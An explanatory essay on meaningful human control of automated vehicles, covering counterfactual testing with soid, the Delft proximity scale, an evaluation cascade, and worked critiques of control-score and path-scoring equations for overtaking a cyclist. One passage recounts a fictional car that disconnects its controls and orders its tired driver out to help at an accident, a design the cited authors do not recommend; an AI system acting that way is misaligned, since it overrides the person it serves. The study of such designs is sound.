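In the second case study, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, to identify people at high risk of ill health. One of its inputs is body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The surrounding program is written for metric units but receives pounds and inches, so the index comes out about 700 times too small. Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has an index of about 36, but the program would calculate 0.05.

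In the test case, the program wrongly classified a person as low risk. In four seconds, soid found that a different weight would have led to a high-risk classification. If the tree's cut-off were an index of 30, that weight would be 147,000 pounds for a person 70 inches tall, and an investigator who saw that figure would presumably suspect an error in the units.

soid analyses the whole program as it runs. A method that examined only the decision tree would miss this fault, because the tree is correct.

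### Proof before deployment

Judson and colleagues would have preferred to verify decision programs before anyone uses them, but they saw three obstacles: no general procedure can verify every program, the computing power required often makes verification uneconomical, and people disagree about what the program should do.

The second obstacle has shrunk a great deal since 2023, at least for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such work used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The project started from existing "fuzz tests", small programs that feed a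 library many varied inputs to try to make it fail. For 239 of these, Claude proved that the program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, assuming a simplified model of the computer. A separate proof-checking program confirmed each proof.

*Pre-QED* (2026) reports that the project uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and ordinary fuzz testing would probably have missed them. The paper also found that each proof covers just one way of using a library, so the library can still have bugs even when the proof holds. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

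These proofs concern the security of software libraries, and almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash. People disagree more about what a car should do at an intersection. Even the "standard" car was free to go out of turn when that seemed safe, which a court might not accept. Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes much less of the difficulty for driving. soid avoids some of that difficulty because the investigator can ask what the car would have done without first specifying everything it should do.

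### Facts without reasons

soid can check one half of tracking, whether a system's behaviour depends on the relevant facts. The reasonable car's decision depended on the turn signal and the impatient car's did not, and the solver can prove this for every scene in the family.

Soid mostly cannot test the other half, whether behaviour depends on people's reasons. An investigator can vary anything that the program receives or stores, so if the designers' permission to cross a solid line were a setting in the software, she could ask what the car would have done with the setting changed. But the reasons behind the three cars' behaviour were conveyed through the rewards used in training, and soid takes the trained model as given. To find out whether a car would have driven differently if its makers had cared more about crashes, someone has to train another car. The researchers in effect did this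 when they built three, and the differences between them are better evidence that behaviour responds to the makers' wishes than any single query is.

The soid tool also cannot distinguish a pathological car built for insurance fraud from one made pathological by a badly designed reward, because both could give exactly the same answers. The fraudsters' car does what its makers want, like the weapon of the commander who orders an unlawful attack, while the other fails to track its makers' reasons. Judson and colleagues leave open how a court should weigh a program's apparent intent against documents showing that its controller intended something else.

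## Layered control loops that order human reasons by distance

soid can establish how a car would have behaved in other circumstances, but someone still has to decide whose reasons it should have followed. From 2017, philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands worked on this question for automated driving. They put the reasons in order of how directly each one bears on the car's movements, from the intention to turn the wheel up to the values of a whole society.

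### Michon's levels and the proximity scale

In 1985 John Michon divided a driver's task into three levels, in a model that became well known in traffic psychology. At the strategic level the driver plans the trip. At the tactical level she chooses manoeuvres, such as overtaking, and at the operational level she steers, brakes and accelerates. The higher levels constrain the lower ones. For example, a plan to leave the motorway at the next exit gives her a reason to change lanes, and therefore to turn the wheel.

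Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, read Michon's levels of driving as a theory of control, in which a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. They think this theory demands too little in the case of automated cars. A passenger who chose the destination would have some control over a car she does not understand at all. Driving software could also count as a controller, although only people can be responsible for a crash. Michon's levels also describe a single driver, so they leave out lawmakers and designers.

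Mecacci and Santoni de Sio widened the model by borrowing from the philosophy of action, where philosophers distinguish *proximal* intentions, about what to do now, from *distal* intentions, which belong to longer plans. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can also be reasons for action, because they coordinate people's plans. The resulting *proximity scale* runs from values and norms through plans to immediate intentions. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more general, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones.

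Only the order of the reasons matters, not the absolute delay. An operator steering a rover on Mars may wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but her intention to avoid a crater is still closer to the rover's movements than the mission plan is.

Different people typically hold the reasons at each distance, so the scale puts people in order as well. For the car stuck behind the cyclist, it might look like this:

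| Kind of reason | Who typically holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Society | Cyclists should be safe and comfortable on the road |
| Norm | Lawmakers and designers | Do not cross a double solid line |
| Plan (strategic) | Driver | Get home by six |
| Manoeuvre (tactical) | Driver | Overtake the cyclist |
| Operation | Driver | Steer left and accelerate |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a rule for settling conflicts between reasons. The car responds to a reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain. For example, a driver steers left to overtake a cyclist where the law forbids it. Steering out and overtaking both conflict with the law, but getting home does not, so the car keeps driving home slowly behind the cyclist.

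This result depends on how far up the scale the designers look for conflicts. Values are more distal than laws, so if the designers decide that having a car close behind for several minutes is bad enough for the cyclist, the law conflicts with a more distal reason and the same rule lets the car overtake. They might avoid the conflict by making the car drop back from 10 metres to 15, which would ease the pressure on the cyclist without crossing the line but would not get the driver home any sooner.

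Ordering reasons by distance therefore doesn't establish which are more important. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this and say other rules could favour proximal reasons to give users more freedom. Their own rule can be quite severe. In one of their stories, a tired man tries to drive past the scene of an accident, but his car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this design, and they think reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

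### Following near reasons but not distant ones

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was well designed to follow his proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not carry out that plan without him. It did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was no longer ready to intervene. If it had recognised this, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more meaningful control, provided it makes the car better at following their reasons.

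*Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about platoons, lines of trucks in which the followers automatically copy the leader's movements. The trucks can drive as little as 0.3 seconds apart, or less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. A driver further back can hardly see past the truck in front and cannot react in time to a sudden hazard.

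In their fictional example, a platoon is heading for the port of Rotterdam. The lead driver skips the signposted exit because he has had bad experiences with it, and he tells nobody. Some of the other drivers notice, grab the wheel and take the exit. The rest follow him and end up stranded in a provincial town. The head of the company fires everyone who arrives late, since any of them could have turned the wheel.

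Calvert and his co-authors disagree with this verdict. Each truck would have responded to its driver's intention to steer but was not designed to respond to the driver's plan to reach Rotterdam. They conclude that none of the drivers in the following trucks had meaningful control, not even those who happened to take the right exit. The lead driver did, because the platoon followed both his intentions and his plan, he understood how it worked, and he knew that others would hold him responsible.

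The attentive drivers can be called lucky because the platoon had taken over their steering and was following the leader's plan instead of theirs. An ordinary truck has no information about its driver's plans either, but she carries them out herself by steering continuously. The study proposes that each truck should follow the leader only while his reasons are compatible with its own driver's. In the story, every truck would then have taken the correct exit automatically.

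### The evaluation cascade

The proximity scale deals with tracking. For tracing, the Delft group devised an *evaluation cascade*, which Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, credit to an earlier analysis of crashes. Assessors list the agents who might have control, such as the driver and the software's designers, and score each of them on a six-point scale, with a maximum of 5, for four aspects:

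- A: exerting operational control;
- B: human involvement;
- C: ability to understand and use the system;
- D: ability to understand one's own moral responsibility for it.

The assessors keep the highest score that anyone achieved on each aspect. They then work down the list, at each step taking the lower of the current aspect's best score and the result so far. If M stands for the best score on an aspect, the final result is

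min(M_A, M_B, M_C, M_D).

The group applied this to a dual-mode car, which either a person or the software can drive. The results after each step were 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5. Someone or something was clearly operating the car, and people were involved, but the result fell to 2 at C because no one on the list understood well enough how the system would behave in practice. The last 2 is harder to interpret because the running result can never rise. It would still be 2 even if the driver were fully aware of her responsibility, although Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat both this awareness and the understanding of the system as weak.

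Real crashes suggest why C might be the weak point. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three of them, including the one in Arizona in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors detected her 6 seconds before the collision, and the software determined 1.3 seconds before the collision that the car had to brake, but Uber had disabled emergency braking. The distracted driver reacted less than a second before impact. The driver was formally responsible for monitoring the car. But strong evidence shows that people who only monitor automation lose track of the situation, so Calvert and colleagues doubt that the drivers in these crashes could judge their own ability to step in.

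The Delft group also held a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners. The examiners thought nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars. Some doubted training was the answer, and the examiners as a group did not want monitoring to become a key part of driving.

The cascade is flawed for tracing because it takes the best score on each aspect separately, so the scores for C and D can come from different people. Suppose the engineers score 5 for understanding the system and 1 for recognising their responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. If A and B are also 5, the final score is a perfect 5. But no single person meets both requirements, which is the same responsibility gap as in the example of the programmers and the commanders. A better rule would take the lower of C and D for each person and then the highest of those results,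 which gives 1 in this example.

### Would other assessors get the same score?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the scoring as subjective and do not report whether independent assessors agreed. The formula makes some disagreements matter much more than others. In the dual-mode example, lowering the first score from 5 to 4 would not change the final score, but raising the score for understanding from 2 to 3 could raise it to 3. Adding someone to the list of people can also raise the final score but never lower it, so two careful assessors might disagree because only one included a safety engineer.

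Assessors could fix some of this by working from a written description of what each score means, scoring the same car independently and publishing how often they agree. They could also base C partly on a test of what drivers know about the system's limits. A good test for D would be harder to find, since a driver can easily say she is responsible without having thought about what that involves. For now, the cascade is probably more useful for finding a weak point in one design than for ranking cars that different teams have assessed.

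### The 2023 and 2025 frameworks

The original scale contained only people and their reasons. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, added vehicles and infrastructure to make an *integrated system proximity framework*. Designers and lawmakers can build their reasons into both, for example through road markings or the conditions in which a car may drive itself. In the cyclist scene, the solid line is now part of the system and conveys the lawmakers' reason to the car.

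The 2023 framework also describes how control can improve over time. In *implicit proximal updating*, a driver or a self-learning car changes through experience, perhaps by keeping a larger distance after a near miss. In *explicit distal updating*, somebody further from the road makes a deliberate change, such as a software update or a training course. Calvert, Johnsen and George express the designers' aim as

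Reasons(ADCS) → Reasons(human) + b,

where ADCS is the automated driving control system and b is a safety buffer, such as extra time for the driver to take over. This resembles an equation, but nobody can add seconds to a reason. It is better understood as advice to make the car's reasons match people's and to leave a margin in case they don't.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, generalised the framework beyond driving. It has nine principles, one of which, redundancy, was not previously part of the theory. It arranges the system in three layers:

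- the technology, its user and any remote supervisor;
- the designers, the user's training and the surroundings;
- government, regulators and society.

For an AI system that diagnoses patients, Calvert suggests specifying whether the physician, the hospital or the provider is ultimately responsible. A physician would approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the system would alert her when its confidence was low.

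The general version covers reasons in less detail. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because people still have to define and validate the reasons for each system. The group had already tried to quantify some of them in equations for the cyclist case. In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) writes that designers still need mechanisms to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons.

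### In what sense these are control loops

The Delft frameworks contain several processes in which information comes back and changes what happens next. They do not give each one a speed, but their examples suggest very different ones:

| Process | What comes back | What responds | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Gap, speed, signals from other vehicles | Driving software | Fractions of a second |
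| Taking over | Warnings, the view of the road | Driver | 2 to 26 seconds |
| Learning | Near misses and other experience | Driver or self-learning software | One event to many trips |
| Redesign | Crashes, complaints, media reports | Manufacturer or regulator | Days to years |

The takeover times come from an experiment that the 2023 framework cites. The 2018 platooning study cites the same experiment for a figure of more than 30 seconds. Even in 26 seconds, a truck at 80 km/h covers almost 580 metres.

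Calvert and colleagues illustrate redesign with video games in Teslas. At the end of 2020, Tesla began letting people play games on the central screen while the car was moving. The games were meant for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while the car steered itself. The American road safety regulator opened an investigation in late 2021, and about a week later Tesla locked the games in moving cars. The software update was fast, but Tesla made it only about a year after the problem began.

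Only the driving process is clearly a feedback control loop, as in the rule that keeps the car 10 metres behind the cyclist. Redesign has signals and responses, but no agreed quantity to measure and no target from which a regulator could work out how large a correction to make. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call meaningful human control "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory".

Engineers who design platoons also study *string stability*, which is whether a small change in speed fades or grows as it passes from truck to truck. The 2018 study deliberately leaves this out to concentrate on human influence. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, refer to it as separate technical research. They cite delay as the reason a following driver cannot be expected to prevent a sudden crash, but they do not calculate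 how it affects the whole system.

The rule for following the cyclist, with its correction of 0.5 metres per second for each metre of error, shows what such a calculation involves. If the car responds immediately, the error e fades away. If its measurement of the gap is τ seconds old, the error changes according to

de/dt = −0.5 × e(t − τ),

and it fades only if τ is less than π seconds, or about 3.1. With a longer delay the car keeps correcting for a gap that has already changed, and swings further and further from its target.

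Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 framework includes an analysis like this for the slower processes, and it would be difficult to describe a regulator's behavior with an equation. But regulators could run into a similar problem. If they base new rules on crashes from two years ago, they may be correcting software that the manufacturer has already replaced.

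## A single control score for overtaking a cyclist

Five years before Calvert's general framework, two members of the Delft group tried to put human reasons into equations that a car's software could use. *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) expresses meaningful human control as a single number and simulates a highly automated car overtaking a cyclist. Unlike in the double solid line example, the car has just enough room to pass within its own lane, but it has to time the pass carefully because the cyclist weaves from side to side.

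They treat control as a matter of degree and define it as

MHC = Tracking + Tracing.

### Safety and travel time

Tracking is itself a sum of two reasons:

Tracking = R_safe + R_dur.

R_safe measures how well the car satisfies people's wish to avoid accidents and not to make anyone feel unsafe. R_dur measures how well it satisfies the driver's wish for a short trip, so a low R_dur means the driver is losing time. On the proximity scale, safety is a tactical reason here and travel time is a strategic one.

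The safety reason depends on the car's speed v, its sideways distance from the cyclist, w_cyc, and its distance from the centre line of the road, w_CL:

safety = [log(a₁ × w_cyc / v) + log(a₂ × w_CL / v)] / b

R_safe = max(min(safety, 1), 0).

The second equation replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because the danger of driving very close to something can be severe but falls quickly with distance. The parameters a₁, a₂ and b adjust the sensitivity, and the article sets a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 5.

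With these settings the safety reason is always zero. The lane has 1.2 metres of room left after subtracting the widths of the car and the cyclist. If the car drives at 12 metres per second with 0.6 metres on each side, each fraction is 0.05, its natural logarithm is about −3, and the safety formula gives −1.2. For a positive result, the product of the two distances would have to exceed the square of the speed, which is 144, but with 1.2 metres of room it cannot exceed 0.36.

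The simulated car overtakes, which the decision rule would never allow if R_safe were zero, so the program must have differed from the printed equation and settings. It may have measured the gaps in centimetres, which would give the car in the middle an R_safe of 0.64.

Even with that change, the formula gives the cyclist and the centre line equal weight, because a₁ and a₂ are equal. A car that passes 10 centimetres from the cyclist and 110 from the centre line scores 0.41, and so does a car with those distances reversed. If the opposite lane is empty, almost anyone would want the car to leave the wider gap beside the cyclist.

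The travel-time reason is

R_dur = c₁ / T^(1/c) + (1 − c₁) × (v₀ − |v − v₀|) / v₀,

where v₀ is the desired speed and T is the time it takes to pass the cyclist, which grows while the car waits. The formula appears to use the c-th root of T, which is a cube root with the article's setting of c = 3. Setting c₁ = 0.8 gives most of the weight to time and the rest to speed. If T is in seconds and the car overtakes at its desired speed, R_dur is 1 after one second, 0.6 after 8 seconds and 0.47 after 27. A driver's patience therefore runs down quickly at first and more slowly later.

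### Knowledge and capacity

Calvert and Mecacci divide tracing into knowledge and capacity on the one hand and moral awareness on the other. Knowledge can come from driving lessons, from experience or just from reading the car's manual. Moral awareness means that people know the generally accepted values and accept responsibility for what the car does. To keep the model simple, the authors assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role, and leave this part out. What remains is

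Tracing = Kn × Cap,

where Kn is knowledge and Cap is capacity.

Knowledge starts at a base level d₁ and grows with k, the number of encounters with the cyclist so far. A parameter h controls how fast it grows, but the article gives no value for it. With h = 1,

Kn = d₁ + (1 − 1/k) × (1 − d₁).

With the article's d₁ = 0.4, knowledge is 0.4 at the first encounter, 0.7 at the second, 0.94 at the tenth and almost 1 at the two-hundredth.

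Capacity depends on the share of encounters that have gone badly, s:

Cap = d₂ + min(1 − q × s, 1) × (1 − d₂).

Here d₂ = 0.5 is the base capacity and q = 2 is the weight of the penalty. If 10% of encounters have gone badly, capacity is

0.5 + (1 − 2 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.9.

The "min" has no effect, because 1 − q × s can never be more than 1. The expression can become negative, however, so the base capacity is not really a minimum. Capacity is 0.5 if half of the encounters go badly and 0 if all of them do.

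### The decision to overtake

The basic decision rule is that the car overtakes when

Tracing × R_safe > R_dur.

While the car waits, R_dur falls, and as the cyclist weaves, R_safe rises and falls. The car pulls out once passing is safe enough compared with how well it is still satisfying the driver's wish to get on. Calvert and Mecacci then rewrite the rule as

2 × Kn × Cap × R_safe − R_dur > 0.

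They added the 2 to balance the variables and write that it "has no physical meaning", but it makes a big difference to the car's behaviour. Suppose R_safe stays at 0.5, and the car is at its tenth encounter and has had one bad encounter, so Kn = 0.94 and Cap = 0.9. The car then waits about 2 seconds before overtaking, but would wait about 46 seconds if the 2 were removed.

Experience also matters a lot. At a first encounter, with Kn = 0.4, Cap = 1 and the same R_safe of 0.5, the car would have to wait 64 seconds. After 8 seconds behind the cyclist, the car needs an R_safe above 0.75 to overtake at its first encounter, but only about 0.35 at its tenth. A skilled driver can perhaps pass safely with less room than a beginner, but k increases with each encounter whether or not anyone has learned from it.

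Before overtaking, the software also chooses a distance and a speed by solving

Tracking(w_cyc + 0.01 × n, v) → max,

where n is the number of bad encounters so far. The correction is supposed to widen the desired gap by a centimetre each time something goes wrong. Tracing does not appear in the optimisation because it changes only between encounters. The car therefore tries to maximise tracking, not the whole control score.

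### Two hundred encounters

Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters, each lasting up to 60 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and the car's desired speed is 12. The cyclist's usual position is half a metre from the kerb, and the equation for the weaving is

w(t) = 0.6 × sin(−t/5) + 0.2 × M(t),

where M(t) is a random number between 0 and 1. A wide enough swing takes up all the room in the lane.

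To pass the cyclist, the car must gain 12 metres: 5 for the following distance, 5 for its own length and 2 as a buffer. This takes 1.5 seconds at a relative speed of 8 metres per second. Once the car starts to overtake, it continues whatever the cyclist does. If the cyclist moves into its path, the program records a bad encounter, meaning one that would end in a collision unless the car did something to avoid it.

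Over the 200 encounters, bad ones became less frequent, the car overtook sooner and the control score rose. The car's speed stayed at 12 metres per second, so only distance and timing changed. Calvert and Mecacci attribute the rising score to combined improvements in safety, travel time, and knowledge and capacity.

Some of that rise was certain before the simulation began. If capacity stayed at 0.9 throughout, tracing would still go from 0.36 at the first encounter to 0.90 at the last, because k goes up. The drop in bad encounters is more interesting, but a car that left a centimetre more room after every mistake might achieve the same drop without any control score. The paper does not compare its method with another, on the grounds that such a comparison would not be valid for a demonstration of this kind. Running the same simulation with Kn fixed at 0.4 would have been a simple way to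 find out how much the count of encounters contributed.

The bad encounters also affect the wrong half of the score. When a cyclist moves into the car's path, the simulated car does not respond during the 1.5 seconds of overtaking. The cyclist's movement is a relevant fact, so the lack of response is a failure of tracking, but the model counts it as a loss of capacity, which is part of tracing.

### Whose knowledge grows

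Tracing concerns a human's understanding, but the knowledge in the 2020 model belongs to "the vehicle/driver" and increases each time the car meets a cyclist. If the car's owner looked at a phone through all 200 encounters, Kn would still rise from 0.4 to almost 1, even though the owner had learned nothing.

The owner might understand the car less well by the end. At first it waits behind cyclists for a long time, and later it passes them within seconds. An owner who remembers the car's early caution would be surprised by this change and could be less ready to intervene. The designers might still understand the car, but the number of encounters isn't evidence that they do, either.

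Later work from Delft describes the human side more carefully. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that people have more meaningful control when they have more practical skill and theoretical knowledge of the system. Calvert describes a user's learning separately from a machine's. In simulator experiments, Suryana found that researchers cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. This is a problem for Cap as well as Kn, because the model calculates capacity entirely from how the overtaking went.

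A better measure of knowledge might be how often the driver can correctly say, just before each encounter, what the car will do. If the driver is right six times out of ten, Kn could be 0.6. It would fall if a software update made the car harder to predict. The same test would work for a designer or a remote supervisor. It would at least measure something about a person, but it would cover only one manoeuvre, and a person can predict what a car will do without knowing why.

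### Adding or multiplying

The larger problem is that the score adds tracking and tracing together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call both conditions necessary, but in a sum of the two, a high score on one can make up for a zero on the other.

Calvert and Mecacci say they give the two conditions equal weight. But the tracking score is the sum of two reasons and can reach about 2, while the tracing score cannot exceed 1, so strong tracking can make up for very weak tracing. Three invented cars show the effect. Car A responds very well to people's reasons, but nobody understands it. Car B does moderately well on both conditions. Car C tracks as well as car A, and its driver understands a little about it. The product and the minimum in the table use half the tracking score, so that both conditions run from 0 to 1.

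| Car | Tracking (out of 2) | Tracing (out of 1) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

Adding the scores rates car A as under more meaningful control than car B, even though nobody can answer for what car A does. Multiplying them or taking the minimum gives car A a score of zero, which is correct if tracing is necessary for meaningful control.

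Calvert and Mecacci call the choice of a sum arbitrary and see no evidence for or against it. But they give a good argument for multiplying when they explain why tracing is a product. Knowing how to drive is no use to a driver who cannot move or give instructions, so knowledge should count for nothing when capacity is zero. The same reasoning applies to combining tracking and tracing. If no one understands the car or their responsibility for it, excellent tracking does not close the responsibility gap.

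The paper's decision rule already multiplies tracing by the safety reason, so a car with zero tracing never overtakes. The sum affects only the score that researchers read afterwards. It may do little harm when they follow one car over time, since a car that improves on both conditions scores higher under any of the three methods. It is misleading for comparing different cars, or when one condition improves while the other gets worse.

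Choosing between a product and a minimum is harder. The product puts car C slightly ahead of car B, because very good tracking partly makes up for weak tracing. The minimum puts car B well ahead. The minimum better fits the idea that both conditions are necessary, but it works only if a score of 0.5 means equally good performance on tracking and tracing, which nobody has established. It also doesn't rise when only the stronger condition improves. The product's ranking, however, does not depend on the units. Leaving tracking on its original scale would double every product but keep the cars in the same order.

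Neither method determines how much of each condition is enough. For approving cars, it would probably be better to report tracking and tracing separately and require a minimum level of both. If a regulator required 0.4 on each, only car B would pass. The regulator would have to defend the 0.4, but a combined score also contains a similar judgement and makes it harder to see.

The tracking score has a similar problem. A car with an R_safe of 0 and an R_dur of 1 scores the same as a car with 0.5 on both, so the driver's saved time can offset the danger to the cyclist. Adding is more defensible here than for the two conditions, because reasons often compete and not every reason has to be satisfied. Still, most people would want some minimum level of safety before travel time counted at all. Suryana's later method for scoring planned manoeuvres evaluates each person's reasons separately before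 combining them.

### Law and social values

Calvert and Mecacci say that many of their formulas and parameter values are arbitrary, though chosen with some logic, and that readers should not make too much of the absolute numbers. They also argue that no one can establish a theoretical maximum of meaningful human control, so a score makes most sense in comparison with another, such as the same car's earlier score. Their equation does have a maximum, which is about 3 if passing takes at least a second. That maximum reflects only two tracked reasons and one simplified version of tracing, and a car that reached it could still be breaking the law.

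The model leaves out norms, values and law because they are complex. Santoni de Sio and colleagues later explained that just describing how society's values influence the level of risk people accept would be a massive undertaking. But norms, values and law are the distal reasons, and under the rule Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had suggested a year earlier, a distal reason overrides a driver's plan that conflicts with it. The model therefore scores the car only on reasons that the omitted ones would override in a conflict.

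On the road with the double solid line, the equations don't represent the line's legal meaning. They include the centre line only as something to keep away from. An engineer could easily add the law as a fixed limit that rules out any path across a solid line, whatever its score. But that would mean deciding in advance that the legislature's reason always takes priority over the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's lost time.

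## Scoring planned manoeuvres against several people's reasons

The Delft group later tried to keep the driver's and the cyclist's reasons in the calculation alongside the law. They began by asking experts which reasons a car should take into account.

### Interviews with 18 experts

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, invited 35 specialists in automated vehicles and interviewed the 18 who accepted. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. All but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain.

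The experts first described what a car should take into account when planning any manoeuvre. The researchers sorted their answers into thirteen categories of reasons: safety, traffic rules, social legitimacy, fairness, the environment, efficiency, comfort, public acceptance, local customs, interaction with other road users, continuous control of the vehicle, the driver's readiness to step in, and the handover of control. They also placed the reasons on the proximity scale, where one category can appear at several levels. Obeying traffic rules, for example, is both a social norm and a tactical reason for the car to drive predictably.

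Suryana reports that the last four interviews added no new category. But five of the thirteen categories rest on a single expert's remarks, so a slightly different group of experts might have produced a different list.

The experts then watched a video of the cyclist scene with the double solid line. In this version the passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time only if the car keeps its speed, but the cyclist is riding half as fast. When asked what would happen next, some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Five thought the driver would take over and pass.

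Some of the 18 experts also volunteered what the car *should* do, and most of those who did favoured crossing the line. The study cites six of them, who gave reasons including smoother traffic, the cyclist's stress and the driver's frustration, though it elsewhere describes one of the six as favouring strict rule-following on principle. Only one expert, the group's sole legal specialist, said the car should stay behind.

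A separate question asked whose intentions should matter most. One expert refused to rank them because legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. Suryana gives the other 17 answers:

| Person | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

He derives three guidelines from the interviews. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first. The car obeys the law by default. Any exception must serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the car.

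### From reasons to numbers

A motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path over the next several seconds, can often produce more than one candidate path. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) score each candidate by how well it serves three people. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable.

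At each moment, every person has a score between 0 and 1:

policymaker = e^(−0.2 × x)

driver = e^(−0.2 × (t − 10))

cyclist = e^(−0.2 × (8 − d)) × e^(−0.2 × (s − 5)).

The car is x metres over the centre line and d metres from the cyclist. It has spent t seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist and s seconds within 8 metres. Each expression applies only when the car crosses the relevant limit; otherwise the score is 1. The driver's score, for instance, stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds of close following and returns to 1 whenever the car is more than 12 metres away. The limits come from a companion study, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), which based them on research into how drivers and cyclists behave.

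The method averages each person's score over the whole path to get F, then combines the averages:

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃).

The weights w add up to 1 and determine how much each person counts. B is a "balance" factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0. A person could have several reasons, each with its own weight, but here each person has only one reason. The planner selects the path with the highest S.

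### Four candidate paths

The test road is 7 metres wide, with no oncoming traffic and a speed limit of 30 km/h. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h, and the car can either overtake with a small, medium or large gap or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

Some simplified paths show how the formulas produce this ranking. Suppose each plan lasts 20 seconds. An overtaking car spends 4 seconds at a constant 3, 4 or 5 metres from the cyclist, measured from the car's centre, which is then 0.25, 1.25 or 2.25 metres over the line. For the other 16 seconds it is back in its lane and well clear. The following car stays 6 metres behind throughout. The small-gap overtake gives the cyclist a score of 0.37 for 4 seconds and 1 for 16 seconds, so the average is

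(4 × 0.37 + 16 × 1) / 20 = 0.87.

The same method gives the other scores:

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.955 |
| Medium gap | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.949 |
| Large gap | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.946 |
| Following | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.681 |

Following the cyclist scores poorly because it annoys two of the three people. Among the overtakes, the one with the small gap scores highest because moving 2 metres further from the cyclist lowers the policymaker's score by about 0.06 and raises the cyclist's by only about 0.04. These differences are tiny, but the selection rule always selects one manoeuvre, even if the people's reasons don't determine which is best.

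The medium gap can never win outright in this example. The exponential curves are shaped so that a path halfway between two others scores less than their average, so one of the extremes always does better. Suryana and colleagues varied the weights and likewise describe regions where the small gap, the large gap or following wins, with only ties elsewhere. This property of the formulas is awkward because people often want a compromise path when reasons conflict.

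### A supervisor that calls for a new plan

In the companion study, the same kind of score tells the car when to reconsider. A supervisory program recalculates the three scores at every time step and calls for a new plan if

min(policymaker, driver, cyclist) < 0.7.

The planner looks for the path with the lowest penalty, which depends on the path's length, its smoothness, its closeness to obstacles and whether it enters areas that traffic rules prohibit. The penalty for entering a prohibited area is normally so high that the planner treats the opposite lane much like an obstacle. After an alarm, the planner can lower that penalty temporarily and search for a path across the line. A separate controller then steers the car along the new path.

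Suryana and colleagues simulated one overtaking scene with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car kept stopping and starting behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds, when the driver's score had already fallen to zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line, passed the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dropped during the pass and then recovered.

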